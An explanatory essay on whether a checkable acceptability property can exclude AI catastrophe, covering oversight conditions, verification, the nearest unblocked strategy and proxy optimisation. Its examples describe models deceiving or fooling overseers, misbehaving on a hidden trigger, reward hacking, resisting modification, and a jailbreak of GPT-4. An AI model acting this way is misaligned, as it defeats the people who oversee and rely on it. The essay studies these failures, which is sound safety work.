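# Whether one property can be both verifiable and strong enough to exclude AI catastrophe

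## Why researchers look for a checkable property that excludes catastrophe

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Part of the field deals only with outcomes so bad and so hard to reverse that even one would be too many. Researchers who work on this worst case often set aside how well a system does its job and look for a guarantee that it never does one kind of terrible thing. They want to find a condition on the system or its behaviour that someone can check and that no catastrophic system meets. Such a condition is called an acceptability property. Researchers disagree about whether any single property can be both checkable and strong enough to exclude catastrophe.

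### Average-case and worst-case guarantees

Developers ordinarily train a machine learning model by choosing a loss function, which scores how wrong each output is, and adjusting the model until its average loss over the training examples is low. If the inputs the model receives in use resemble those examples, its average loss in use should be low too. This is an average-case guarantee, and it does not cover any particular input. A model that answers well 999,999 times in a million and disastrously once has an excellent average. A worst-case guarantee is the claim that the model never fails in a given way on any input it may receive.

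For much ordinary software, good average performance is enough. *Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, explains why. When the payoff from each decision is small, a change in the inputs makes the system perform poorly for a while, until its developers retrain it on the new data and it adapts. The bad decisions it makes in the meantime do little harm, even in total. Christiano compares this to a regret bound in online learning, which is roughly a cap on how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed choice would have done. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, satisfies such a bound when the loss is convex (shaped like a single bowl). Theorists can usually prove much less for neural networks, so even the low-stakes case rests partly on experience.

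The argument fails for catastrophes, because retraining comes too late. *Learning with catastrophes*, also by Christiano, defines a catastrophe as an event that people are unwilling to let happen even once, and gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Traditional machine learning typically cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions. Christiano offers a model in which weaker assumptions suffice, but he leaves open how to design practical algorithms for it.

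Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call these two regimes low-stakes and high-stakes, and they tried to study the second using a harmless task. They took a program that suggests continuations of a text and used a classifier to filter out suggestions in which someone is injured. People, some of them using a software tool, then searched for the classifier's failures so that the researchers could train it to avoid them. Fictional injuries stood in for catastrophes because the researchers were aiming for very high reliability, for which good average performance would not be enough.

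Chatbots also behave differently on ordinary and adversarial inputs. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4 how to end all humans. The model refuses, but it answers if the user appends a suitable string of characters or wraps the request in a story about a mother who used to read out a napalm recipe at bedtime. Carlini says models like this look aligned on natural inputs, but people want them to be aligned in some worst-case setting.

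### How much a clean test record supports

Developers could test more, and Evan Hubinger used a simple model to work out how much assurance they would gain if those tests found no failures.

Let *p* be the probability that the AI behaves acceptably on any one trial. Assume that the trials are independent and identically distributed: no trial influences another, and every trial, in testing and in deployment alike, comes from the same distribution of situations. Nobody knows *p*, so start with a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* acceptable trials and no failures, Bayes' rule turns the uniform prior into a distribution with density (*n* + 1)*p*ⁿ. The chance that *m* further trials all go well is the average of *p*ᵐ over that distribution, which comes to (*n* + 1)/(*m* + *n* + 1). The chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

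*m* / (*m* + *n* + 1)

| Acceptable trials so far (*n*) | Further trials (*m*) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99% |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The risk depends on the ratio of testing to use. If a system passes a million clean trials and then makes a million decisions in the world, the formula gives even odds that at least one of those decisions is unacceptable. Reducing that risk to one in a million would take about a trillion clean trials before deployment, and few products are tested a million times more than they are used.

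Much of the difficulty comes from having to rule out even one failure. Hubinger found much better odds for deployments that can survive a failure or two, but a catastrophe by definition leaves no room for a second try. With the uniform prior, the chance of two or more failures is *m*(*m* − 1)/((*m* + *n*)(*m* + *n* + 1)), where *n* is the number of clean trials so far and *m* is the number of further trials. For a million clean trials and ten thousand further ones, that is about 0.01%, compared with 1% for at least one failure.

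The uniform prior is open to challenge because it gives no weight to the possibility that the system never fails. Suppose someone instead puts half of their initial belief on *p* being exactly 1 and spreads the other half evenly. After a million clean trials, they would put the chance of a failure in the next million at about one in two million, compared with 50% under the uniform prior. Nearly all of that improvement comes from the initial belief, which itself needs a reason. A proof about the system could provide one, but more trials of the same sort could not do so on their own.

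The assumption that testing and deployment look alike is harder to defend. They differ at least in date, which a model that has read a lot of web text may be able to estimate. Hubinger repeats a sharper example of Christiano's about RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody had published at the time. A model could behave well unless its input contains those factors, which it can recognise with one multiplication. It would pass any number of tests without luck, because building a test that exposes it would require its developers to factor the number, which they cannot do. Somebody may well publish the factors once the model is in use, and the model could then misbehave.

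Making tests indistinguishable from deployment would not rule out deliberate misbehaviour either. Suppose a model gains only if it behaves well in all *n* tests and then misbehaves at least once in *m* deployment uses. Its best strategy is to misbehave at random, with the probability *p* of behaving well each time chosen to maximise *p*ⁿ(1 − *p*ᵐ). If it passes the tests, its chance of misbehaving in deployment is then *m*/(*m* + *n*), almost exactly the same as the chance of accidental failure.

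Developers can search for failures through adversarial training, which Ziegler and colleagues used. An adversary (a person or another program) looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the developers train the model on what it finds. This works much better than random testing but still misses some failures. Christiano illustrates this by supposing that the *N*th failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. A year has about 2²⁵ seconds, so a year's search would find roughly the first twenty-four failures, and finding the twenty-fifth would require a search about twice as long. Once deployed, a model encounters far more inputs than any developer can test.

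### Acceptability, and the failures that matter most

If testing cannot provide a worst-case guarantee for everything a system does, another method might provide one for a small part of it. Christiano defines that part through a notion of acceptability that meets two conditions. First, if the model always behaves acceptably and also achieves a high reward on average, then "we can be happy". Second, requiring the model to always behave acceptably "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

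The two conditions are in tension. Acceptability must be *sufficient*, meaning that an acceptable system cannot cause a catastrophe that the average would conceal. It must also be *competitive*, meaning that an acceptable system is still useful enough, and cheap enough to train, for people to choose it. A rule that the system must never output anything is sufficient but not competitive, while a rule that it must never output one particular swear word is competitive but not sufficient. A separate requirement is that the property be *verifiable*, meaning that a checker can establish it with the evidence and computing power it has.

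Under Hubinger's reading, acceptability does not require competence, so a system can make an honest mistake or fail to do anything interesting and still be acceptable. The candidates he mentions are corrigibility (roughly, leaving people able to correct the system or shut it down), non-deception and myopia (caring only about the immediate task), none of which is a list of good outcomes.

This tolerance for mistakes rests on Christiano's distinction between benign and malign failures. A system fails benignly when it performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle something new, and malignly when it keeps acting competently but toward a goal nobody intended. An accounting program that prints nonsense totals when given an unfamiliar currency has failed benignly. If it instead moved money into its own accounts and altered the records to hide the transfers, the failure would be malign, and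 much harder to notice or undo.

Benign failures can still kill people. Christiano compares them to human incompetence, which is also an existential risk when the stakes are high enough, but he doubts that eliminating them in the worst case is necessary or possible. Malign failures are more dangerous because they work systematically against people, and he thinks they may be easier to rule out. He argues that training makes a model intelligent only in the parts that do something during training. A malign failure has to use that intelligence, so the parts that produce it should have been active, and in principle visible, before the failure occurred. He also calls this argument extremely subtle and easy to get wrong.

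The two kinds are not always distinct. A system might predict what a person wants and then search over all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will favour strategies that score well because of the error, so a plain mistake ends up directing a powerful optimiser against the person's real preferences. Christiano hopes the two kinds would stay more distinct in a system that aims at corrigible behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour, but he calls this hope highly speculative.

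### Verification and specification

Verification aims to prove that no input makes a system behave badly, which could, at least in principle, replace the endless search for failures. Suppose a controller sets a car's speed, in miles per hour, to 10 + 15*a* − 5*b*, where *a* and *b* are sensor readings between 0 and 1. The speed is greatest when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which gives 25, so the controller never sets a speed above 25. Unlike a test, this calculation covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs, including those no tester would have thought of, and it requires no assumption about how often each occurs.

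Real neural networks chain together a great many such steps, with nonlinear ones in between. Calculating the exact range of outputs soon becomes infeasible, and cruder bounds can become too loose for the verifier to certify a property that holds. Christiano considers this complexity one of the two main problems with verification. He doesn't think the problem is hopeless, because developers can train a model to be easier to verify, and may only need to certify an easy property that the model satisfies by a comfortable margin.

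The other problem is that a verifier needs a specification, an explicit statement of what the system must or must not do. "Never choose a speed above 25" is explicit enough, but "never drive in a way that people would regard as catastrophic" first needs a definition of which outcomes count. A specification about outcomes also requires a world model, a description of how the environment responds to the system's actions, because the formula for the car's speed does not describe pedestrians. Christiano writes that specification at first looks more like "an unfixable deal-breaker" than complexity does, although he suggests ways around it.

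A narrow property appealed to researchers because it would separate avoiding disaster from doing well. Ordinary training, which targets average performance and tolerates some errors, could handle usefulness, while the more demanding worst-case methods would only have to rule out catastrophe. Nobody would have to write a full value specification, a statement of everything people care about that is complete enough to rank any two outcomes, because the checker would never have to decide which of two harmless plans was better. Requiring the property might also reduce a model's capabilities only slightly if some model close to any given model already has it, as Christiano suggests could be true of an easy property.

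The objection to this hope is that a property narrow enough for a program to check leaves some catastrophic strategies open. Broadening the property to exclude them all seems to require the values and knowledge of the world that a narrow property was meant to avoid. If so, no single property can be both verifiable and strong enough to exclude catastrophe.

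## The objection stated premise by premise

The objection combines claims about an AI system, about the property someone wants it to have, and about whoever checks for that property. Around 2020 Hubinger separated these with three predicates, each of which is either true or false of a given model *M*:

- *S*(*M*): the model is non-catastrophic.
- *A*(*M*): the model has the acceptability property.
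- *O*(*M*): the overseer judges that the model has the acceptability property.

*S* stands for "safe" in a weak sense that even a useless model can satisfy. The overseer is whatever does the checking, whether a program, engineers with tools for looking inside the model, or people assisted by AI. *A* and *O* differ whenever the overseer makes a mistake. Hubinger's usual example of *A* is myopia, but the predicates work for any property.

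### Hubinger's six conditions

Two basic conditions connect the predicates. Under the *basic acceptability condition*, every model with the property is non-catastrophic, which is to say that the property is sufficient:

*A*(*M*) → *S*(*M*)

Under the *basic oversight condition*, if a model is non-catastrophic and the overseer judges that it has the property, then it really does have it:

*S*(*M*) ∧ *O*(*M*) → *A*(*M*)

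The oversight condition covers only non-catastrophic models because Hubinger does not want to depend on an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. The condition mostly ensures that the overseer is checking for *A* and not something else.

Three predicates allow eight combinations. The two conditions exclude three of them and leave five:

| Non-catastrophic (*S*) | Has the property (*A*) | Overseer approves (*O*) | Description |
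|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Acceptable and approved |
| Yes | Yes | No | Acceptable, but the overseer fails to see it |
| Yes | No | No | Harmless, but lacks the property |
| No | No | No | Catastrophic, and the overseer catches it |
| No | No | Yes | Catastrophic, and the overseer misses it |

A catastrophic model that fools the overseer satisfies both basic conditions, so the overseer's approval does not guarantee that a model is safe. Hubinger proposes to prevent training from ever producing such a model. Training changes a neural network in small steps, and two of his conditions concern the path those steps take.

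Under the *buffer condition*, no single step can turn an acceptable, approved model into a catastrophic one. Training must pass through a buffer of harmless models that the overseer rejects before it can reach a catastrophic model. Under the *oversight gradient condition*, every training step inside the buffer moves the model away from the catastrophic region. If the overseer checks the model only once every *N* steps, the buffer must be at least *N* steps wide.

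Hubinger leaves catastrophic models out of the buffer even when the overseer can catch them. Suppose a model starts to deceive its overseer clumsily and the overseer notices. Training then adjusts the model to win more approval, and the smallest change that achieves this may be to make it deceive more skilfully. It would look to the developers as if the overseer had found a problem and training had fixed it. A buffer that held early in training could also vanish later, once the model is competent enough to hide its deception from the start.

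All this assumes that training does not begin with a catastrophic model. Hubinger leaves that assumption off his list because it does not depend on the choice of *A*. He thinks a randomly initialised network is very likely safe, since a network has to understand its own training before it can deceive anyone about it. He is less sure that the starting model is safe when developers take an existing language model and try to make it safe.

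The last two conditions concern competitiveness. The *performance competitiveness condition* requires that the best acceptable and approved model is not much worse than the best non-catastrophic model. The *training competitiveness condition* requires that adding the check does not make training much harder. Merely rewarding acceptable behaviour during training would be easier, but it gives only an average-case guarantee, as Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*.

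Hubinger himself notes that the buffer and performance conditions conflict. A wide buffer makes it harder for training to reach a catastrophic model, but it also rules out every harmless model inside it, and the best one may be there. He also warns against making the property too specific. If it fixes exactly how the model must work, developers can't train a model more competent than they know how to specify, which leaves little reason to use machine learning.

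A mechanical check would make much of this unnecessary. If the overseer were a program that never approved a model without the property, *O*(*M*) → *A*(*M*) would hold for every model, including deceptive ones. Together with *A*(*M*) → *S*(*M*), this would give *O*(*M*) → *S*(*M*), so every approved model would be non-catastrophic, whatever path training took. Hubinger's basic oversight condition is weaker than this guarantee. The dilemma is an argument that nobody can have the stronger one.

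### Four premises

Researchers have voiced parts of the dilemma in different places, but there seems to be no single canonical statement of the whole. Put together, the parts make an argument with four premises:

1. A property that a program can check mechanically leaves some catastrophic strategies open.
2. A capable search, whether by the training process or by the trained system, finds those strategies.
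3. A property that leaves no catastrophic strategy open must encode what counts as a catastrophe and what causes one.
4. Encoding that is as hard as writing a full value specification.

If all four premises are true, developers who choose a narrow property will run into a catastrophe that it permits, and those who choose a broad one must first do the work they hoped to avoid.

Premise 1 is almost the same as the conclusion, because a property that leaves a catastrophic strategy open is by definition not sufficient. It therefore needs independent support, either from examples or from premises 3 and 4, which explain why a program could not verify a sufficient property. Premise 2 is needed because some people accept that such a strategy is left open but doubt that any system would use it.

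The programming language Rust provides an example for premise 1. Its compiler includes a "borrow checker", which rejects programs that might misuse the computer's memory. A program that passes "might do a lot of things, but it won't do that", according to *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that works on software verification. A program that wipes a hospital's records can pass if it handles memory correctly. This example shows that one familiar checkable property is narrow, but not that every checkable property is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) accepts that developers may solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions, but denies that such successes add up to a general guarantee. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents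 that combine a language model with a general-purpose computer. It argues from an undecidability proof that guardrails, lists of forbidden or permitted actions, and certifications can provide only imperfect safety.

*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) gives an argument for premise 2. Almost anything in the environment is a possible source of resources, so a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to disrupt the environment unless something restrains it. Restraints may not hold, because there are many ways around them and because they are part of the environment that the system can change. If one harmful strategy is blocked, the system's search may therefore settle on the nearest unblocked strategy.

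This argument applies only if a catastrophe would help the system reach its goal or score well in training. A route-planning program with internet access could flood a hospital's servers with requests, but doing so would not help it find shorter routes. Premise 2 becomes more plausible as the goal becomes more open-ended and the search covers more strategies. It may be false for a weak system with a small task.

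Premise 3 contains two claims, one about values and one about causes. The claim about causes fits the design in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), in which a verifier checks an AI system against a safety specification written in terms of a world model. Großmann argues that without an accurate world model, even a precise statement of human intentions would not be enough to judge consequences. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The work looks harmless, but a pathogen that relies on a closely related interaction may emerge later or already exist unnoticed, which no inspection of the AI system would reveal, and the same capability could then help someone do harm.

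Whether *S*(*M*) is true depends on more than the model *M*, because whether a model causes a catastrophe depends partly on what people connect it to and which other systems it meets. Franco and Gershenson argue that agents that are provably safe on their own can still behave unsafely in a group. For *A* to imply *S*, the property must therefore exclude catastrophe in every setting where people might use the model, or the guarantee must state which settings it covers.

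One way to do without a world model is to use a safety specification that holds in all possible worlds, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* includes at the far end of its scale of options. Such a specification does not depend on how the world responds, so it needs no account of what causes catastrophe. But it may forbid much that would be harmless in the actual world.

Premise 4 draws on Christiano's "deal-breaker" remark about specification, which was about verification in general. He sketched three ways around the problem and found none satisfactory on its own, but they made him hopeful that verification could still be useful. A commenter on his post was more pessimistic and thought specification was a deal-breaker unless developers combine verification with other methods, because "we can't write down a good specification for what we want".

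The commenter and Christiano also discussed whether an overseer's judgment could replace a written specification. Most verification techniques consult the specification constantly and rely on this being fast, whereas consulting an overseer takes a lot of resources. Christiano replied that using an overseer would make verification more resource-intensive but not impossible, and that the increase could be small if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn. The commenter agreed that the extra resources were not a clear obstruction. That eases the worry about training competitiveness, but nobody in the exchange explained how to extend an overseer's judgments reliably to every possible input.

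The comment about "what we want" does not establish premise 4, which claims that specifying catastrophe is just as hard as specifying everything we value. A catastrophe specification only has to separate disasters from everything else, so premise 4 needs its own argument. *Extinction Risks from AI* suggests one, which is that the concepts people care about depend on abstractions that are difficult to ground in physics and therefore difficult to state formally. Checking "nobody dies" doesn't require ranking good outcomes, but a checker still has to identify people and deaths in whatever terms its world model uses. If most of the difficulty lies in grounding such concepts, a catastrophe specification is only slightly easier to write than a full value specification.

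*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* takes the opposite view, arguing that a safety specification can be more conservative than a statement of human preferences because it only has to list the states a system may or may not enter in a given setting. Developers can specify good performance separately and then solve a reach-avoid problem, in which the system must reach a goal while avoiding the forbidden states. For example, a warehouse robot might have to reach a shelf without entering any aisle where people are working, a requirement that developers can write down without a theory of the good life.

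This reply is convincing for the robot, and it shows that premise 4 is too strong as a claim about every setting. How far the reply applies to other settings depends on which part of the specification is hard. Großmann separates the normative problem of choosing a target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will cause. Considering only catastrophes makes the normative problem easier, since people who disagree about how to live mostly agree that they do not want to be killed. It helps much less with working out which actions would kill them. A defender of the dilemma could therefore give up premise 4 as worded and rely on the difficulty of knowing what an action will cause, which premise 3 already includes.

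### Sufficient does not mean equivalent

Premises 1 and 3 have a more basic flaw. They treat a sufficient property as if it had to follow the boundary between catastrophic and non-catastrophic systems exactly. That would make *A* equivalent to *S*:

*A*(*M*) ↔ *S*(*M*)

Sufficiency requires only the arrow from left to right. Every acceptable model must be non-catastrophic, but any number of non-catastrophic models may be unacceptable.

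A weight limit on a bridge works the same way. An engineer can set a limit of two tonnes on an old bridge with good evidence that it can hold anything up to that weight. This takes far less knowledge than working out exactly which lorries would make the bridge collapse, which would require knowing the state of every beam, how each lorry spreads its load and perhaps the wind that day. The limit is not unsafe just because it turns away many lorries that would have crossed safely.

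An extreme case of this is a counterexample to the dilemma as stated. Setting every number in a neural network's final layer to zero makes the network output zeros for every input. Let *A* be the property that the final layer contains only zeros. A short program can check this by reading those numbers, without analyzing the rest of the network, and no deceptive model can fool it. As long as people treat a row of zeros as "do nothing", no model with this property will take a catastrophic action.

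The do-nothing network satisfies the basic acceptability and oversight conditions, as well as the stronger requirement that *O* imply *A* for every model. Its property is mechanically checkable and leaves no catastrophic strategy open, so premise 1 is false. Premise 3 is also false, because the property is defined without reference to people, deaths or pathogens. However, doing nothing is harmless only where people can manage without the system, which is not the case in a hospital that has handed its ventilators over to an AI controller.

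At the other extreme, someone could let *A* be *S*. Then *A* trivially implies *S*, and *S* and *O* together trivially imply *A*, however bad the overseer is. An overseer that approved models by tossing a coin would satisfy both basic conditions and let through about half of the catastrophic ones. The basic conditions therefore admit one property that is useless and another that may be impossible to check. Hubinger's other conditions count against both. The do-nothing property fails the performance condition. Letting *A* be *S* leaves no harmless models without the property, so the only remaining buffer is the harmless models that the overseer rejects by mistake.

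### Verifiable, sufficient and competitive

The conflict, if there is one, is among three demands on a property, namely that it be verifiable, that it be sufficient, and that competitive systems can have it. Adding the third demand repairs the argument. Premise 1 becomes the claim that any property that a program can check and competitive systems can have leaves some catastrophic strategies open. Premise 3 becomes the claim that any property that rules out every catastrophic strategy and still admits competitive systems must encode what counts as a catastrophe and what causes one. The do-nothing network no longer refutes either premise, because nobody would choose it over a working product.

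*What is it to solve the alignment problem* also treats competitiveness and verification as separate components of a safety goal. Another component is scaling, or how confident someone wants to be that a technique will work on more capable models. Scaling matters here because competitiveness is relative. A restriction that leaves a system only slightly behind today's rivals may leave it far behind once they improve, even if the restricted system has not changed.

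Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that it is feasible, and some of their doubts concern competitiveness. In a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has given a talk criticising formal verification, wrote that the approach suits well-understood, closed domains, which exclude things like natural language. He called it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound over-approximations are feasible, or that anyone will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. A sound over-approximation never passes a dangerous action but may flag harmless ones, and it is vacuous if it flags nearly everything. Another commenter asked how much economically valuable work such AI systems could do if people used them only for tasks they could formally verify. Neither comment proves that the approach must fail or that it would exclude most useful work,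 but its supporters would need working systems to answer them.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that no general method of verification can be sound, complete and tractable. A sound method never certifies a system that lacks the property being checked, a complete method certifies every system that has it, and a tractable method has a running time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This trilemma sounds similar to the dilemma, but it takes the property as given and limits what a checker can do, whereas the dilemma is about which property to choose. A developer can often give up completeness. The checker will then reject some acceptable models, which sacrifices some performance but lets nothing dangerous through.

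A toy example shows the three demands coming apart. Suppose a company has 1,000 candidate models for managing its customers' computer networks. Of these, 900 are non-catastrophic, and the other 100 would sooner or later destroy data on which many lives depend. Each model has a usefulness score from 0 to 100. A rival already sells a system that scores 80, so customers will ignore anything below that. The company considers three properties:

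| Property | Models that have it | Catastrophic models among them | Highest score among them | Can a program check it? | Demand it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never outputs anything | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Competitive |
| Never issues the command that deletes backups | 700 | 40 | 97 | Yes | Sufficient |
| Is non-catastrophic | 900 | 0 | 90 | No | Verifiable |

The silent models are safe, but nobody will buy them. The rule against deleting backups leaves plenty of useful models, but 40 of them destroy data in another way, such as by overwriting the backups with new files. If the company picked one of the 700 at random, its chance of getting a catastrophic model would be 40 in 700, or about 6%. In practice, it would pick the model with the highest score. Suppose that overwriting backups raises a model's score by freeing up storage, and that the top model, which scores 97, is one of the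 40. The company would then be certain to pick a catastrophic model. This is the effect described in premise 2, and it is why a small share of bad models is little reassurance when a company selects for performance.

Requiring models to be non-catastrophic would be ideal if anyone could check it. The company might ask its engineers to judge, and they might approve 850 of the 900 harmless models along with 5 of the 100 catastrophic ones. If one of those 5 has the highest score of all the approved models, the company will deploy it.

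Nothing in the arithmetic rules out a fourth property. It might be that a model can only restart machines from a fixed list and fill in a standard status form. Suppose 300 models have this property, none of them is catastrophic, the best scores 82, and a program can check whether a model has it. The property would then meet all three demands, even though it excludes 600 harmless models, including the one that scores 90. Someone defending the dilemma has to show that no such property exists for AI systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and someone refuting it has to find one and give good evidence that it admits no catastrophic models.

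## Narrow properties and the strategies they leave open

Many AI systems choose what to do by generating options, scoring each one against a goal and picking the highest. If a rule forbids the top option, the other scores stay the same, so the system picks the next-highest one, which often scored well for the same reason. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that developers should expect this whenever they try to make a system safe by forbidding the bad behaviour they have seen or thought of.

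### Patching a goal

Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI system the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As the programmers make it more capable, it considers more options and starts planning to give people heroin. They catch this in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which it administers heroin. It switches to cocaine. They penalise the other prohibited drugs, and it tries to invent one that isn't on any list. They penalise forcing any psychoactive drug on people, and it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run an advertising campaign so that people take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the system goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to change it against its will, and it notices that it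 could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

The last patch looked like a success because the system could not yet think of the option that would get round it. Yudkowsky expects this pattern under three preconditions:

- The system chooses actions by their consequences, or runs some other search in which a blocked option can lead it to a similar one that meets the same criterion.
- The domain is so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours of the blocked option.
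- The system has no exact definition of what people value in that domain.

Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain. Someone who forbids a program to play in the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them works like the centre. Chess is rich, but its rules define a win exactly, so nobody has to keep patching a chess program to stop it winning in the wrong way.

In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold some ships back from battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships for this and swapped them with front-line ships when those were damaged. The organisers changed the rules so that swapping took longer. According to Lenat, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed, including one in which a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet.

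Alignment researchers call a problem *patch-resistant* when they expect simple fixes to fail or to move the difficulty somewhere else. Such a problem may still be solvable, because the term is relative to what people currently know how to build. Someone might believe that a system with a complete grasp of human values would need no patch to stop it from giving people heroin, and still call the problem patch-resistant because nobody knows how to build such a system.

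### Banning one strategy and banning a class

Suppose a power company uses an AI system to reduce demand during a week of hard frost. The system scores each strategy from 0 to 100 by how much demand would fall. Some strategies would leave thousands of homes without heating, and many people would die.

| Strategy | Score | Deadly? | Opens a circuit breaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the eastern suburbs | 95 | Yes | Yes |
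| Disconnect the western suburbs | 94 | Yes | Yes |
| Disconnect every suburb in turn, a day at a time | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Lower the voltage until heating systems shut down | 88 | Yes | No |
| Send a false gas alert telling people to turn off their heating | 85 | Yes | No |
| Pay factories to close for the week | 62 | No | No |
| Discharge the grid's batteries at peak times | 55 | No | No |
| Disconnect empty warehouses whose owners have agreed | 50 | No | Yes |
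| Pre-heat offices at night | 41 | No | No |
| Dim the street lights | 12 | No | No |

The company could try four different rules:

| Rule | Strategies it removes | What the search then returns | Score | Deadly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never disconnect the eastern suburbs | 1 | Disconnect the western suburbs | 94 | Yes |
| Never open a circuit breaker | 4 | Lower the voltage | 88 | Yes |
| Never leave an occupied home without heating | 5 | Pay factories to close | 62 | No |
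| Use only batteries, pre-heating and street lights | 7 | Discharge the batteries | 55 | No |

Banning one strategy takes a single point away from the system and protects nobody. The ban on opening circuit breakers covers a whole class of strategies, and a program can easily check it, but it forbids the harmless act of disconnecting the empty warehouses while still permitting the harmful one of lowering the voltage. A weaker system that had not thought of lowering the voltage or sending a false alert would respond to this ban by paying factories to close, and the company would conclude that the rule worked.

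The heating rule excludes exactly the deadly strategies. But to enforce it, a checker needs knowledge of which homes are occupied, what low voltage does to a boiler and how people react to an alert. According to premise 3, a sufficient property must contain this knowledge.

The short list of permitted actions requires no such predictions while the system is running, and it scores only 7 points below the best harmless strategy. Arbital also recommends this approach, which limits a system to categories people have actively approved instead of allowing everything they have not yet banned. Someone still needs good evidence that the approved actions are harmless in any amount and combination. Emptying the batteries, for example, could be deadly if a hospital relies on them.

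The example also depends on the scores. If paying factories had scored 96, the search would have chosen it without any rule. Premise 2 therefore needs a reason to expect harmful strategies to score higher than harmless ones.

### A theorem about incomplete goals

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that under certain conditions, pursuing an incomplete goal far enough always does harm. Its model describes the world with *L* attributes, numbers that each measure something a person values. The person's utility *U* rises with every attribute. A function *C*, which also rises with every attribute and cannot exceed zero, represents limited resources. When *C* is zero, raising one attribute requires lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a robot a proxy, a goal that depends on only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the robot increases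 the proxy as far as possible.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of them were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, so the state would not be final.

That result may be tolerable if the lowest values are tolerable. The main theorem covers the cases in which it is not. The theorem assumes, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every number *u*, the set of possible states with utility of at least *u* is compact.) Then for any level of utility, however low, optimising the proxy eventually reduces the person's utility to that level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds for every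 incomplete proxy of this kind and every method of optimising it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four attributes may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, that revenue and engagement start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7:

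| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, which would encourage the designers to continue. After the halfway point it does harm, and the last 0.14-point gain in the proxy lowers utility by nearly 2 points. The loss stops there only because well-being is assumed not to go below zero.

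A goal can also go wrong even when it includes what people ultimately want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for the real goal and a small one for a step on the way to it. After reaching the real goal, the agent must spend a long time elsewhere before it can earn much again, so it can earn a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal.

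These results are about objectives, but an acceptability property is a constraint. The theorem assumes that the robot may move to any physically possible state, and a constraint removes that freedom. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must keep every omitted attribute at its starting value, an appropriate proxy rises exactly as much as true utility does. That requirement rules out the swap used in the proof, where the robot gives up a little of one attribute to gain a little of another.

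Excluding catastrophe would take even less. Suppose diversity and well-being are tolerable at 4 or above, and the recommender may not let either fall below 4. It will lower both to 4 and raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each, for a true utility of about 19.7. Setting this limit doesn't require a more complete proxy or a decision about how much well-being is worth in advertising revenue.

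The constraint has to cover every attribute whose loss would be catastrophic. If it sets a minimum only for diversity, the recommender still drives well-being to zero. Someone also has to measure the attributes, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say community well-being is extremely challenging to measure. They expect that making a robot leave a large and unknown set of attributes alone will remain difficult.

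The analysis also covers the case where people can replace the proxy as the robot works. If the robot might destroy a huge amount of something for a tiny gain, the best worst-case guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, which makes it much like the do-nothing network. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react, well-chosen updates to the proxy can guarantee an improvement.

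### Coding models and the checks they face

Current evidence about premise 2 comes mostly from programming, where developers routinely score models by running tests on the code the models write. A model that scores well in a way its developers did not intend is *reward hacking*. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed scoring rules, which developers fix by changing what they reward, from environments with too few constraints, which they fix by blocking the unintended routes. It adds that the boundary is fuzzy, and coding tasks often have both faults.

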